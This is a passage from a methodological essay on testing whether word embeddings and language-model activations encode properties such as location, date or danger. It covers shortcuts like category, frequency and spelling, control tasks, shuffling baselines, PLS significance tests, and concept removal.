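GloVe explains about half of the variation in coordinates but barely orders places within a country. Its predictions mostly sort names into parts of the world, and not very precisely. Llama-2 sorts them much better and also has a modest advantage within countries, but that advantage adds little to its R². When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for the correct country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences Llama-2 predicted between places in the same country therefore made its predictions worse on balance.

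For dates, within-group knowledge could hardly affect the score. The people in the dataset span nearly 2,800 years, while dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of only 29 years. Half of GloVe's predictions were off by more than 175 years and half of Llama-2's by more than 95, so neither model was precise enough to order people within a century.

Vectors can contain information about differences within a group even when the within-group correlation is low. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama-2's activations that a linear function of the country label could predict, and R² fell almost to zero. But a new mapping fitted to what remained reached within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, up from 0.35 and 0.23. The original mapping had apparently favoured the large differences between countries over the small ones within them. Also removing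 the remaining structure that the activations shared with static vectors lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size barely changed them. Static vectors therefore seem to contain some information about location within countries, even though a mapping fitted to all places at once barely uses it.

### The words behind the coordinates

Barenholtz also looked for words that a mapping from GloVe might exploit. For each of 15,923 common words, Barenholtz measured how similar its vector was to each place name's vector, then correlated those similarities with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising", "centred" and "privatisation". Names of western places were closer to words tied to American universities and cities, such as "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Names of southern places were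 closer to words such as "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". The words closer to names of northern places, which included "theorem" and "xerox", had no obvious interpretation.

The strongest correlations were about 0.45. These are the extremes among thousands of words, so some may be accidental, but the correlations with British spellings make sense. Text about India or Australia is more likely to use British spellings than text about California. A spelling can therefore help predict longitude without containing information about distance or direction.

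Removing directions from the vectors gave similar results. Without the 20 directions that best represented country names, R² for latitude fell by 0.095, about three times the drop for matched random words. Removing the directions for compass words lowered R² no more than removing those for random words. Most of the original 0.47 remained after each removal, so no single group of words accounts for the result.

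### Leaving out a whole continent

A random split puts some French towns in the training set and others in the test set. Barenholtz therefore held out each of five continents in turn, and did the same for five periods containing roughly equal numbers of historical figures. Each R² below is calculated from the pooled predictions for all five held-out groups. The last row shows the approximate score for ignoring the name and predicting the average of the other four groups. It is a rough estimate based on typical coordinates and dates for each group.

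| Input | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Average of the other groups | about −0.3 | about −0.7 | about −0.4 |

When a continent is left out, every mapping does worse than predicting the overall average, and so do mappings from static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries. Leaving out the Americas moves the average of the remaining places east, so even a predictor with no information about the names scores well below zero (last row). The language models score close to this predictor, and the word vectors score worse.

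GloVe's typical longitude error for Oceania was 168 degrees, almost halfway around the globe. This may be because the predictions rely on similarity, and the vectors for Australian and New Zealand names resemble those for other English-speaking places far to the west.

The results were different for unseen periods. GloVe and word2vec score below zero but probably well above an uninformed guess, and the two language models score slightly above zero. A likely reason is that vocabulary changes gradually. Someone who died in 1700 shares some associations with people from the centuries before and after, so a mapping can place an unseen period between its neighbours. For the period from 1600 to 1814, GloVe's median error was 183 years, while guessing the average of the other periods would probably miss by almost 400. The century shortcut is less arbitrary than the country shortcut because centuries,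 unlike continents, have an order, which the vectors partly reflect.

### Word frequency

Static vectors also carry word frequency, which, unlike category and country, need not have anything to do with meaning. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* by shuffling all the words of the English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, so any two words should have been equally similar on average. Yet in skip-gram, GloVe and FastText vectors trained on the shuffled text, common words were highly similar to each other. The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

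The two main directions of variation followed frequency both in vectors trained on the shuffled text and in those trained on the real text. Valentini and colleagues had sampled equal numbers of words from each frequency range, so frequency varied more in their sample than it would among the nouns in a typical set of norms. The result still matters for mappings, because ridge regression and PLS favour the main directions, which gives properties that correlate with frequency an advantage unrelated to their content.

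Part of the reason GloVe vectors trained on shuffled text still reflect word frequency is probably that GloVe ignores pairs of words that never occur together. In shuffled text, the expected count for a pair is proportional to the product of the two words' frequencies. The logarithm of that product is a sum, which GloVe's two bias terms could represent without the vectors. But a pair of rare words with an expected count of 0.1 usually doesn't occur, so GloVe ignores it, and when it does occur, its count is at least ten times too high. The excess depends on how rare both words are, so a sum of two separate terms can't represent it.

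*Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) isolated the effect of frequency by creating artificial variants of a word, each half as common as the one before. The direction of the vector changed smoothly from the most common variant to the rarest, both for 18 variants of "the" and for six variants of a meaningless word. The paper also cites an experiment by Schnabel and colleagues in which logistic regression separated very rare words from all others by the direction of their word2vec vectors. According to *FRAGE* (2018), the nearest neighbours of a rare word are often other rare words with unrelated meanings.

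Frequency can also distort methods that have no fitted weights. Valentini and colleagues scored words for gender by subtracting their similarity to "he" from their similarity to "she", which is semantic projection with one word at each end of the scale. They then deleted random sentences containing "he" until its count fell from about 12 million to about 10,000, while "she" stayed almost as common as before. In the resulting GloVe embeddings, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to score as male. Frequency may also distort projections onto other scales if the words at one end are much more common than those at the other.

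How much frequency contributes to a score depends on two correlations. If a mapping's predictions reflect only a shortcut s, plus unrelated noise, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat y, y) = \mathrm{corr}(\hat y, s)\cdot \mathrm{corr}(s, y)$$

Suppose a rating correlates at 0.4 with log frequency, and the mapping recovers frequency with a correlation of 0.9 on new words. The mapping will then predict the rating with a correlation of 0.36 from frequency alone. That would look like a modest success for a property that is hard to predict, but it is too low to explain the correlations above 0.7 for many of the Binder ratings.

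### Length, spelling, concreteness and emotional tone

The word-length control by Herasimchyk and colleagues showed that BERT's input vectors contain some information about word length. Some of this may come from frequency, since common words tend to be short. Spelling can also affect the vectors more directly, because averaging the vectors of a word's pieces makes words that share a piece more similar. If two words each consist of two pieces and share the piece "berry", their averages have a cosine of 0.5, assuming that all the piece vectors have the same norm and those of different pieces are orthogonal. A mapping could use this similarity to predict "is a fruit" or "is juicy" for a new berry, even though it comes from the shared spelling. FastText also builds word vectors from parts of words, so it could provide the same shortcut.

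Concreteness is a more serious rival explanation for mappings to the Binder ratings, because several kinds of vectors separate concrete from abstract nouns almost perfectly and abstract things have no shape, weight or smell. It accounted for much of word2vec's R² of 0.80 for shape in Carter and colleagues' study, and the errors of their one-hot network allow a rough estimate of how much. If abstract nouns vary no more in shape than concrete ones, a predictor told only which nouns are concrete would have an R² of at least about

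$$1 - \frac{0.04}{0.11} = 0.64$$

Most of the 0.80 could therefore come from concreteness, just as most of the score for coordinates could come from countries. But word2vec also did well on the concrete nouns alone, and that result must come from something else, which could be shape or a finer category such as tools or animals.

Emotional tone is also a shortcut for predicting other ratings. Mappings from GloVe explain about 60% of the variance in how pleasant words are, and properties such as "sad", "pain" and "harm" are unpleasant almost by definition. A mapping that recovered only pleasantness would therefore do fairly well on all of them. Testing whether it distinguishes pain from sadness requires comparing words that are equally unpleasant.

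### Whether category counts as knowledge

Unlike frequency and spelling, category, concreteness and emotional tone are part of what words mean. Someone who learns from text that a raven is a bird has learned something about ravens. People also use categories to infer properties. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, give the example of someone who hears that robins have "T9 hormones" and expects the same of sparrows more than of tigers. They taught language models, including BERT, invented facts such as "robins can dax", and the models also extended these facts to other birds more readily than to other animals. On this view, predicting feathers for an unfamiliar bird is a sensible inference, and it seems unfair to call a mapping's use of category a shortcut.

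Such a mapping does show that the vectors carry meaning, but it shows less than the name of the property suggests, because the prediction combines information from two sources. To predict that a raven has feathers, the mapping needs the vectors to indicate that a raven is a bird, and it needs the properties people listed for other birds in the training set to indicate that birds have feathers. Similarly, word vectors can indicate that Lyon is in France, but the location of France comes from the training coordinates, and the prediction fails if those include no European places.

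Predicting properties from category alone is often good enough for filling gaps in a set of norms. Misra and colleagues found that people had listed "has a mouth" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the CSLB norms, so a mapping that assigned the property to every animal would improve them. Category is not enough to support the claim that text conveys what lemons look like, because lemons and limes are both citrus fruits and category doesn't distinguish them.

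Finer categories make it harder to tell whether a classifier has learned a property or just a set of categories. One that recognises weapons, large predators and narcotics has covered most of what people call dangerous, and a sceptic could describe each further success as one more category. Recognising an unfamiliar kind of dangerous thing would be stronger evidence that it had learned the property. In Sommerauer and Fokkens's crowd-only set, the only disease-like words were "hepatitis C" and "allergy", both labelled dangerous. When they tested one, the other was the only disease-like word in the training set. All the classifiers classified hepatitis C as dangerous, but only the logistic regression did so for allergy. This hints at a more general notion of danger in the vectors, but two words are too few to establish it.

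## Baselines and tests to run before reading a score as evidence

A mapping may score well on "is dangerous" because the vectors reflect danger, because they reflect category, word frequency or spelling, or because even guesses made without regard to the word can score well. To separate these explanations, a researcher can change the labels or the vectors, fit the mapping again and see how much of the score remains.

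### A random label for every word

The best-known control comes from research on contextual language models, where people call a fitted mapping a probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the vectors or has only learned the task from its training labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as "plural noun".

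For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. They drew the labels so that each was about as common as in the real data. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, a contextual model slightly older than BERT:

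| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Reducing the network to 10 units barely lowers its accuracy on the real task but lowers its control accuracy by 12 points.

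Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer has an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to recover there.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the memorised label for a known word and the most common label for any other. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also argued that if a probe can predict a label from the vectors, the vectors contain information about that label, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find.

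That argument uses "encode" in its weakest sense. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, in this sense, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They concede that it may be more useful to ask how easily one can extract that information, and they leave open how to measure this.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) presents a method that prompts a language model for the label. On a control task that assigned each word a random part of speech, the method scored 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy also depends on the vectors, because memorising labels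 is easier when the vectors make each word easy to recognise.

Control tasks remain in use. High selectivity makes memorising an unlikely explanation for a probe's score, but a probe that only detects birds could still be highly selective for "has a beak". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the case when it says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

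### Labels that also work for new words

Most words in a part-of-speech test also occur in the training sentences. If s is the share of test words that do, and c is the accuracy of guessing, the highest possible accuracy on the control task is

$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

Mappings to feature norms are tested on words that never occur in training, so no mapping can predict the random labels of the test words better than chance, however well it memorises. Selectivity is then just the real score minus chance. A linear rule and a network with 1,000 hidden units would have the same selectivity if their real scores were equal.

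*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses probes to read a model's progress through sequences of symbols, with a control that shuffles the labels across whole sequences. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000. The average control accuracy stayed at chance, between 0.2415 and 0.2432, compared with 0.2423 from knowing only the position in the sequence. Such a control confirms that a score is above chance but does not identify the source of the advantage.

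To be more informative, the random labels must depend on a property that training and test items share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states of a language model lead to success on a question. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate.

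The study measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes in its main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so recognising the position can't explain their whole score.

To check whether a mapping's score on a word property reflects more than the words' categories, a researcher can invent many properties, such as "is in drawer A". For each one, a coin toss per category decides whether all the words in that category have it. If "has a beak" scores no higher than the average for invented properties that are about equally common, its score is not evidence that the embeddings encode information about beaks specifically.

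A score above this control would suggest that the vectors reflect something besides the chosen categories, but that could still be word frequency or spelling. The comparison is also unfair to properties that vary within categories, because the invented properties have the same value for every word in a category. "Is dangerous" could score lower than an invented property even if the vectors reflected danger quite well. Shuffling the real labels within each category avoids this problem.

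### Shuffling the property table

The basic shuffle moves whole rows of the property table between words, so "raven" may get the properties of "spoon". Each property stays as common as before, and properties that occur together, such as "has a beak" and "has feathers", still do, but the link to the vectors is gone. The score after shuffling includes whatever a constant predictor would get. If the real score is clearly higher, the vectors and the properties are related, but the relation may be due to category, frequency or spelling.

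The stricter version shuffles rows only within categories, so the raven may receive the crow's properties but not the spoon's. Each category keeps its averages, so a mapping that only recognises categories does about as well as before. If the mapping scores higher on the real data than on the shuffled data, it also uses differences within categories. Those differences may still come from finer categories, or from frequency and spelling. The test also has little power when categories are small or uniform. For example, if every bird in the data has a beak, shuffling the birds doesn't change the beak column.

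Either shuffle can provide a p-value. After B shuffles,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{B+1}$$

so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001, and ten can't go below 0.09. The spread of the shuffled scores matters as well as their average. A score 0.10 above the control average is impressive if the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, but not if it is 0.10. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) divides by each control's own spread for this reason, since its two controls differed more in spread than in average.

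For ratings, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge in language models, reports the share of the control's error that the real mapping removes:

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

If the typical error is 0.6 points on the real ratings and 0.8 on shuffled ones, the proportional reduction in error is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. This is easier to interpret than an error of 0.6 alone.

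### Replacing the vectors

Another set of controls keeps the properties but changes the word vectors. The simplest replaces them with random vectors. Any score the mapping still gets comes from the property table, the fitting method or the scoring, including any selection of the best result among many.

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, show how much choosing the best match can raise a score. They sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 categories, such as metals and cooking, and tested whether single GloVe coordinates correspond to them. For a category of n words, they calculated the percentage that were among the 5n highest or the 5n lowest words on a coordinate. Each coordinate's score was that of its best category. These scores averaged 12.0% for GloVe and 5.1% for random vectors.

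For a category of average size (91 words) and a vocabulary of 50,000, chance would put about 0.9% of the category's words at a given end of a coordinate. The random vectors score 5.1% because each coordinate's score is the best result across 110 categories and both ends. Vectors with no information about words can therefore reach more than two fifths of GloVe's score.

Shuffling the rows of the property table is usually a better control than replacing the embeddings with random numbers. It keeps the clusters and main directions of the real embeddings, which random numbers lack, because it is equivalent to giving each word another word's vector.

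A surface baseline replaces the vector with the word's log frequency, its number of letters and counts of short letter sequences such as "ber". Its score shows how much of the original result could be explained by frequency and spelling. One can then fit a mapping to the surface features and the vectors together. If this scores higher than the baseline, these surface features can't be the whole explanation, but the word's category still can.

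Pimentel and colleagues call such an improvement the gain and measure it in bits. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. Knowing a word's BERT vector reduces it to 0.23 bits, knowing its FastText vector reduces it to 0.39, and knowing only which word it is reduces it to 0.64. BERT's gain is therefore 0.41 bits over word identity but only 0.16 over FastText, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. BERT beat FastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested, although in theory its vectors contain everything that FastText's do. They attribute this to limited training data, so a gain of zero doesn't prove that the vectors add nothing.

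The category-only predictor assigns each word the average value of the training words in its category, much as Barenholtz did with countries and centuries. A mapping that beats it must use something other than those categories. Finer categories may explain the improvement, so it makes sense to run this baseline at two levels, such as "animal" and then "snake".

A nearest-neighbour baseline predicts a word's value from similar training words, for example by averaging the values of the five most similar. Comparing a regression with this baseline shows whether the regression's fitted weights improve its predictions. A regression that beats the baseline may still only be separating words into finer categories.

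### Agreement between raters

Disagreement between people limits how well any mapping can do. To estimate this limit, one splits the raters at random into two halves, averages the ratings in each half and correlates the two sets of averages. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the full group's average is

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and the highest correlation to expect between any prediction and that average is $\sqrt{R}$. With r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the limit is 0.87. Unlike the self-mapping ceiling, this limit doesn't depend on the fitting method.

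Rater agreement can help explain a low score but not a high one. It should also be calculated within categories, because people who agree that snakes are more dangerous than soups may disagree about which snakes are dangerous. In that case, no mapping could order the snakes well.

### Significance tests for PLS

In September 2026, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki published two tests of whether PLS predicts a property better than chance. Both begin in the same way:

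1. Split the words at random into two halves.
2. Fit PLS with one component on one half, predict the property for the other half, and correlate the predictions with the true values.
3. Convert the correlation r to z = arctanh(r), which makes its random variation closer to a normal distribution.
4. Repeat with J random splits (usually 50), and calculate the average $\bar z$ and the standard deviation S.

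The fast test then computes

$$t = \frac{\bar z}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_2}{n_1}}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. Here $n_1$ is the number of training words and $n_2$ the number of test words, so $n_2/n_1$ is 1 for equal halves. An ordinary t-test has only 1/J under the root, as if the 50 correlations were independent. They aren't, because all the splits reuse the same words.

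With an average z of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.12 and 50 splits, the correction lowers t from 17.7 to 2.5. In Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's simulations, the uncorrected test gave a significant result at the 5% level in about 40% of cases where the outcome was unrelated to the vectors.

The permutation version keeps the same splits but repeatedly shuffles the property values, using each shuffle in every split and recalculating $\bar z$ to obtain a p-value. This test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works for small samples, provided the words are independent draws from one population. On English word ratings, it took 7.5 to 15 times as long as the fast test, while a conventional cross-validated permutation test took at least 115 times as long.

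According to Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, the fast test is safe with at least 25 items and a stable rank of at least 3. After scaling every coordinate to the same variance, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s_1^2}$$

where $s_1$ belongs to the strongest direction. It equals 1 divided by that direction's share of the variance, so the rule excludes data in which one direction accounts for more than a third. In the extreme case of a single direction, every split finds the same one, and the correction no longer matches how strongly the splits' results depend on each other. English GloVe vectors pass easily, with a stable rank of 17 for 40 words, while a set of infrared spectra had 1.01.

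The threshold of 3 comes from simulations, not a proof, and even with that threshold the fast test is reliable only at the 5% and 10% significance levels. The fast test was also far too conservative with another method, supervised principal component analysis. The permutation version worked with both that method and ridge regression.

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki applied the fast test to their pleasantness ratings, which cover 13,365 English words. They tested the PLS components in order, each on what the earlier ones had left unexplained, and would have stopped at the first that failed. The third and fourth components, which barely improve the held-out score, passed with p-values of about $10^{-24}$ and $10^{-11}$. With so many words, even a tiny improvement can produce a very small p-value.

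We also can't tell what a component means from a significant result. After rotating the first three components to make them easier to read, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki found an axis with "industrial", "containing" and "metal" at one end and "blessings", "faithful" and "compassion" at the other. They interpret it as a correction for the main direction's errors on technical and emotional vocabulary, not as a second kind of pleasantness. The test covers the joint prediction from all three components and provides no separate p-value for this axis.

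The paper itself notes that a significant result shows the fitted subspace predicts the property better than chance, but doesn't identify the concept behind it. Even a property like "is in drawer A" would usually pass both tests.

### Choosing k and testing many properties

Choosing the number of components, k, without using the test words requires a second round of cross-validation inside the first. With ten parts, the researcher sets one aside and divides the words in the other nine again, for example into five groups. The researcher picks the k that does best across those five groups, refits the mapping on all nine parts with that k, and then tests it on the part set aside. The chosen k may differ from one test part to another.

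The choice of settings can also bias a comparison with controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* fits its control probes, which use random labels, with the penalty chosen for the real labels. This saves time and keeps the settings identical, but only the real labels get settings tuned for them. For an exact permutation test, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki require repeating every training step that uses the property values, including the choice of k.

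The chosen number of components, k, is not the number of concepts in a property. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki built an artificial property from a single direction in GloVe vectors, their rule for choosing k usually selected five or six components. With independent random vectors, it selected two.

Testing many properties creates another problem. If none of the 2,526 McRae properties had any relation to the vectors, about 126 would still pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00002 here and requires more than 50,000 shuffles. A less strict procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest rank i for which

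$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m tested properties by p-value, smallest first, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts all properties up to that rank. With q = 0.05, at most 5% of the accepted properties should be false positives on average, if the tests are independent or positively related. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend their permutation test for any such procedure, because the fast test is unreliable for small p-values.

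A third option uses the fact that properties such as "has a beak" and "has feathers" rise and fall together. The researcher shuffles whole rows, expresses each property's score in standard deviations above its own control average, and records the highest value across properties for each shuffle. A property passes if its unshuffled score, in the same units, exceeds the level that this maximum reaches in only 5% of shuffles. Excluding very rare properties before looking at any results also helps, whichever correction is used.

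### A worked audit of "is dangerous"

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has static vectors for 300 nouns, and 20 people have rated how dangerous each thing is. Words with an average above the middle of the scale count as dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70 | 30 |
| Tools | 25 | 75 |
| Foods | 5 | 95 |

The 100 dangerous and 200 harmless words form 20,000 pairs. A PLS mapping, with k chosen inside the training folds, gives the dangerous word the higher held-out score in 17,400 of them, so its AUROC is 0.87. Shuffling the labels across all words gives an average AUROC of 0.50, and none of 999 shuffles reaches 0.87. The p-value is 0.001, or 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction if the researcher tested 40 properties, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the score.

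A category-only predictor ranks every animal above every tool and every tool above every food. It orders 14,275 pairs correctly and 1,275 incorrectly. The remaining 4,450 pairs consist of two words from the same category, which the predictor can't separate. Counting each of these ties as half correct gives

$$\frac{14{,}275 + 2{,}225}{20{,}000} = 0.825$$

The three category labels alone are therefore enough to produce most of the improvement from 0.50 to 0.87. The 4,450 pairs within categories are more informative, and the mapping orders 3,115 of them (0.70) correctly.

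| Labels and input | All pairs | Pairs within one category |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels, real vectors | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Labels shuffled across all words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random vectors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frequency, length and letter sequences | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Invented properties assigned by category | 0.99 | – |
| Labels shuffled within categories | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Category only (three categories) | 0.825 | 0.50 |
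| Category only (twelve finer groups) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Average of the five nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| One rater compared with the others | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The 0.99 for invented properties shows that the mapping separates the three categories almost perfectly. "Is dangerous" scores lower because it varies within each category. Selectivity is 0.37 if the control shuffles labels across all words, but 0.06 if it shuffles them within categories.

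Even so, these controls don't explain all of the score. The within-category shuffles average about 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so 0.70 is more than four standard deviations above their mean. A baseline using frequency and spelling reaches only 0.54. A single rater reaches 0.88, so the mapping covers about half the distance from guessing to human performance.

Finer groups, such as snakes, farm animals, blades and fruit, account for nearly all of the remaining score. Within categories, predicting from a word's fine group alone gives 0.68 and copying from neighbours gives 0.67, so the regression's 0.70 is hardly better than either. Only 900 pairs have a dangerous and a harmless word from the same fine group. The mapping orders 56% of these pairs correctly, and the standard deviation under shuffling is 5 points, so the p-value is about 0.12.

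The researcher can report that the vectors help separate dangerous from harmless things within broad categories, but not that they do so among snakes or among blades. Testing four times as many words in these groups, with a similar mix of dangerous and harmless ones, would roughly halve the standard deviation. If the mapping still ordered 56% of the pairs correctly, the result would then be significant at the 5% level.

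## What a successful mapping can establish

People can disagree about what a mapping shows even when it beats every baseline. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, there is little point in asking whether vectors contain information about a word's label, because we already know the answer.

### The information argument

They measure information as the drop in uncertainty about a label Y once one knows the vector X:

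$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If 40 of 541 nouns are birds, there are 0.38 bits of uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen noun is a bird. A lookup table can return the answer for every distinct vector, so no uncertainty remains once the vector is known, and the vectors contain all 0.38 bits. The same holds for an arbitrary list of 40 nouns. By this definition no embedding is more informative than another, and it makes no sense to ask which properties the vectors encode best. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and write that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the representations.

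They compared fastText vectors with randomly initialized vectors that do little more than identify the word. Under their definition, a fastText vector can't contain more information than the word's identity, yet their probes left less uncertainty about parts of speech with fastText in all eleven languages. In Tamil, with about 6,300 training words, the remaining uncertainty was 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 with the identity vectors. In Czech, with 1.2 million, it was 0.11 and 0.35. FastText probably helps because a rare or unseen word's identity vector gives the probe no useful information, while its fastText vector lies near those of similar words.

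Researchers can, then, test the more demanding sense of "encode", which is whether a simple rule fitted on some words also works on others. A measure by Xu and colleagues counts only the information that a chosen family of rules can use. Pimentel and colleagues mention it as one possible measure of how easy information is to extract, and *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from vectors, adopts it.

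How well a linear rule fits depends heavily on the number of words. Least squares on 300 random coordinates explains on average 300/540, or 56%, of the variance of any property across 541 words, but less than 0.1% across a vocabulary of 400,000. Random vectors are therefore almost useless to a linear rule for the language as a whole, even though a lookup table could recover any property from them.

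### Similarity or properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion from their experiments with false properties. They argue that BERT's vectors and the feature norms share information about how similar concepts are, but not about the properties behind that similarity.

Part of their argument is that a cosine doesn't reveal which properties produced it. Here are two small property tables, invented to show this:

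| Word | Properties | Word | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | yellow, fruit | raven | bird, black |
| strawberry | fruit, red | canary | bird, yellow |
| flame | red, yellow | parrot | bird, green |

On each side, every word has two properties and shares exactly one with each of the other two, so every cosine is 0.5. The three birds all share one property, while the lemon, the strawberry and the flame have no single property common to all three. This difference can't be detected from the cosines.

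Herasimchyk and colleagues also reject the objection that if the vectors reproduce the similarities between concepts in the norms, the shared properties behind those similarities may have emerged in the vectors too. They argue that this objection mistakes correlation for explanation, because the similarities in the norms and in the vectors probably have a common cause. Two animals have more in common than an animal and a building, so people list similar properties for them and writers use their names in similar contexts.

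Vectors can help to predict a property even if the two are related only through a common cause. A barometer helps to predict storms in the same way, because falling air pressure moves the barometer and also accompanies storms. But in such a case, successful prediction doesn't show that mentions of the property in the text shaped the vectors. The vector for "raven" might be much the same if no writer had ever mentioned a beak.

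A more basic reply to the claim that mappings find only similarity is that a property in a vector space can only be a pattern in the positions of the words. The dot products between words determine those positions, apart from a rotation or reflection of the whole space, so they also determine whether a plane separates green things from everything else. Ridge regression uses only dot products and the training labels, as its dual form shows. Objecting that it has found geometry would count against any property in any embedding, including one that writers mention constantly. The contrast in *LLMs Explain't* between "geometric similarity" and "semantic decoding" is informative only if similarity has a narrower meaning.

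I think a successful mapping can have a narrower meaning. Overall similarity compares two words on all coordinates at once, so it is the same for every property, while similarity along one direction can differ between properties. Grand and colleagues point out that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are. A line from "small" to "big" can place them close together, but a line from "safe" to "dangerous" can place them far apart. Their projection uses no ratings of animals, so it can't copy a value from one animal to another. Its success within categories is hard to explain by overall similarity, although something else that varies along the line, such as word frequency, could contribute.

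The most useful test words for a fitted mapping are those that differ from their neighbours. Suppose a researcher finds 30 words whose five nearest training words all have the opposite value for "flies", such as "penguin" among flying birds. Half of the 30 should name things that fly and half things that don't, so that giving the same answer every time gets 15 right, while copying the neighbours gets none. Guessing would get 20 or more right only 5% of the time, so a mapping that does that well is using something the neighbours don't supply. "Ostrich" must stay out of the training set when "penguin" is in the test, because the mapping could otherwise learn about flightless birds from it.

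A second test fits the mapping on some categories and applies it to others. A rule for "is green" fitted on clothes, vehicles and animals should also separate limes from lemons if it tracks colour, but should fail if it only reflects which kinds of clothes and animals tend to be green. Barenholtz proposes similar tests for geography, using places such as Paris, Texas, whose locations differ from what their names and neighbours suggest.

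Herasimchyk and colleagues didn't score such words separately, so their experiments can't rule out that mappings detect some properties. Evidence from other studies varies by property. Sommerauer's classifiers failed to separate colours within categories, which fits the similarity account. They did separate the rhinoceros from the giraffe on danger, which fits the account less well, but there were too few such cases to be conclusive.

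### Removing a direction

A mapping score can't show that any system uses a property. To test for use, researchers try to remove the property from the vectors and check whether a system that takes them as input, such as a classifier or the later layers of BERT, behaves differently. The reasoning, given in *LEACE*, is that a model can't use a concept unless its inputs contain information about it.

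The simplest removal subtracts a vector's component along one direction w of length 1:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

Once the direction w is removed from every word vector, every word scores zero along w. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used this method to make word2vec less biased. They found the main direction of the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he", and removed it from all words that are not gendered by definition. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained GloVe vectors that concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

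Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether debiased word vectors still contained gender information. They took the words that had scored most male or most female before debiasing, excluding explicitly gendered words such as "mother", and tried to predict from each word's debiased vector which group it had come from.

| Test | Word2vec, original / debiased | GloVe, standard / gender-neutral |
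|---|---|---|
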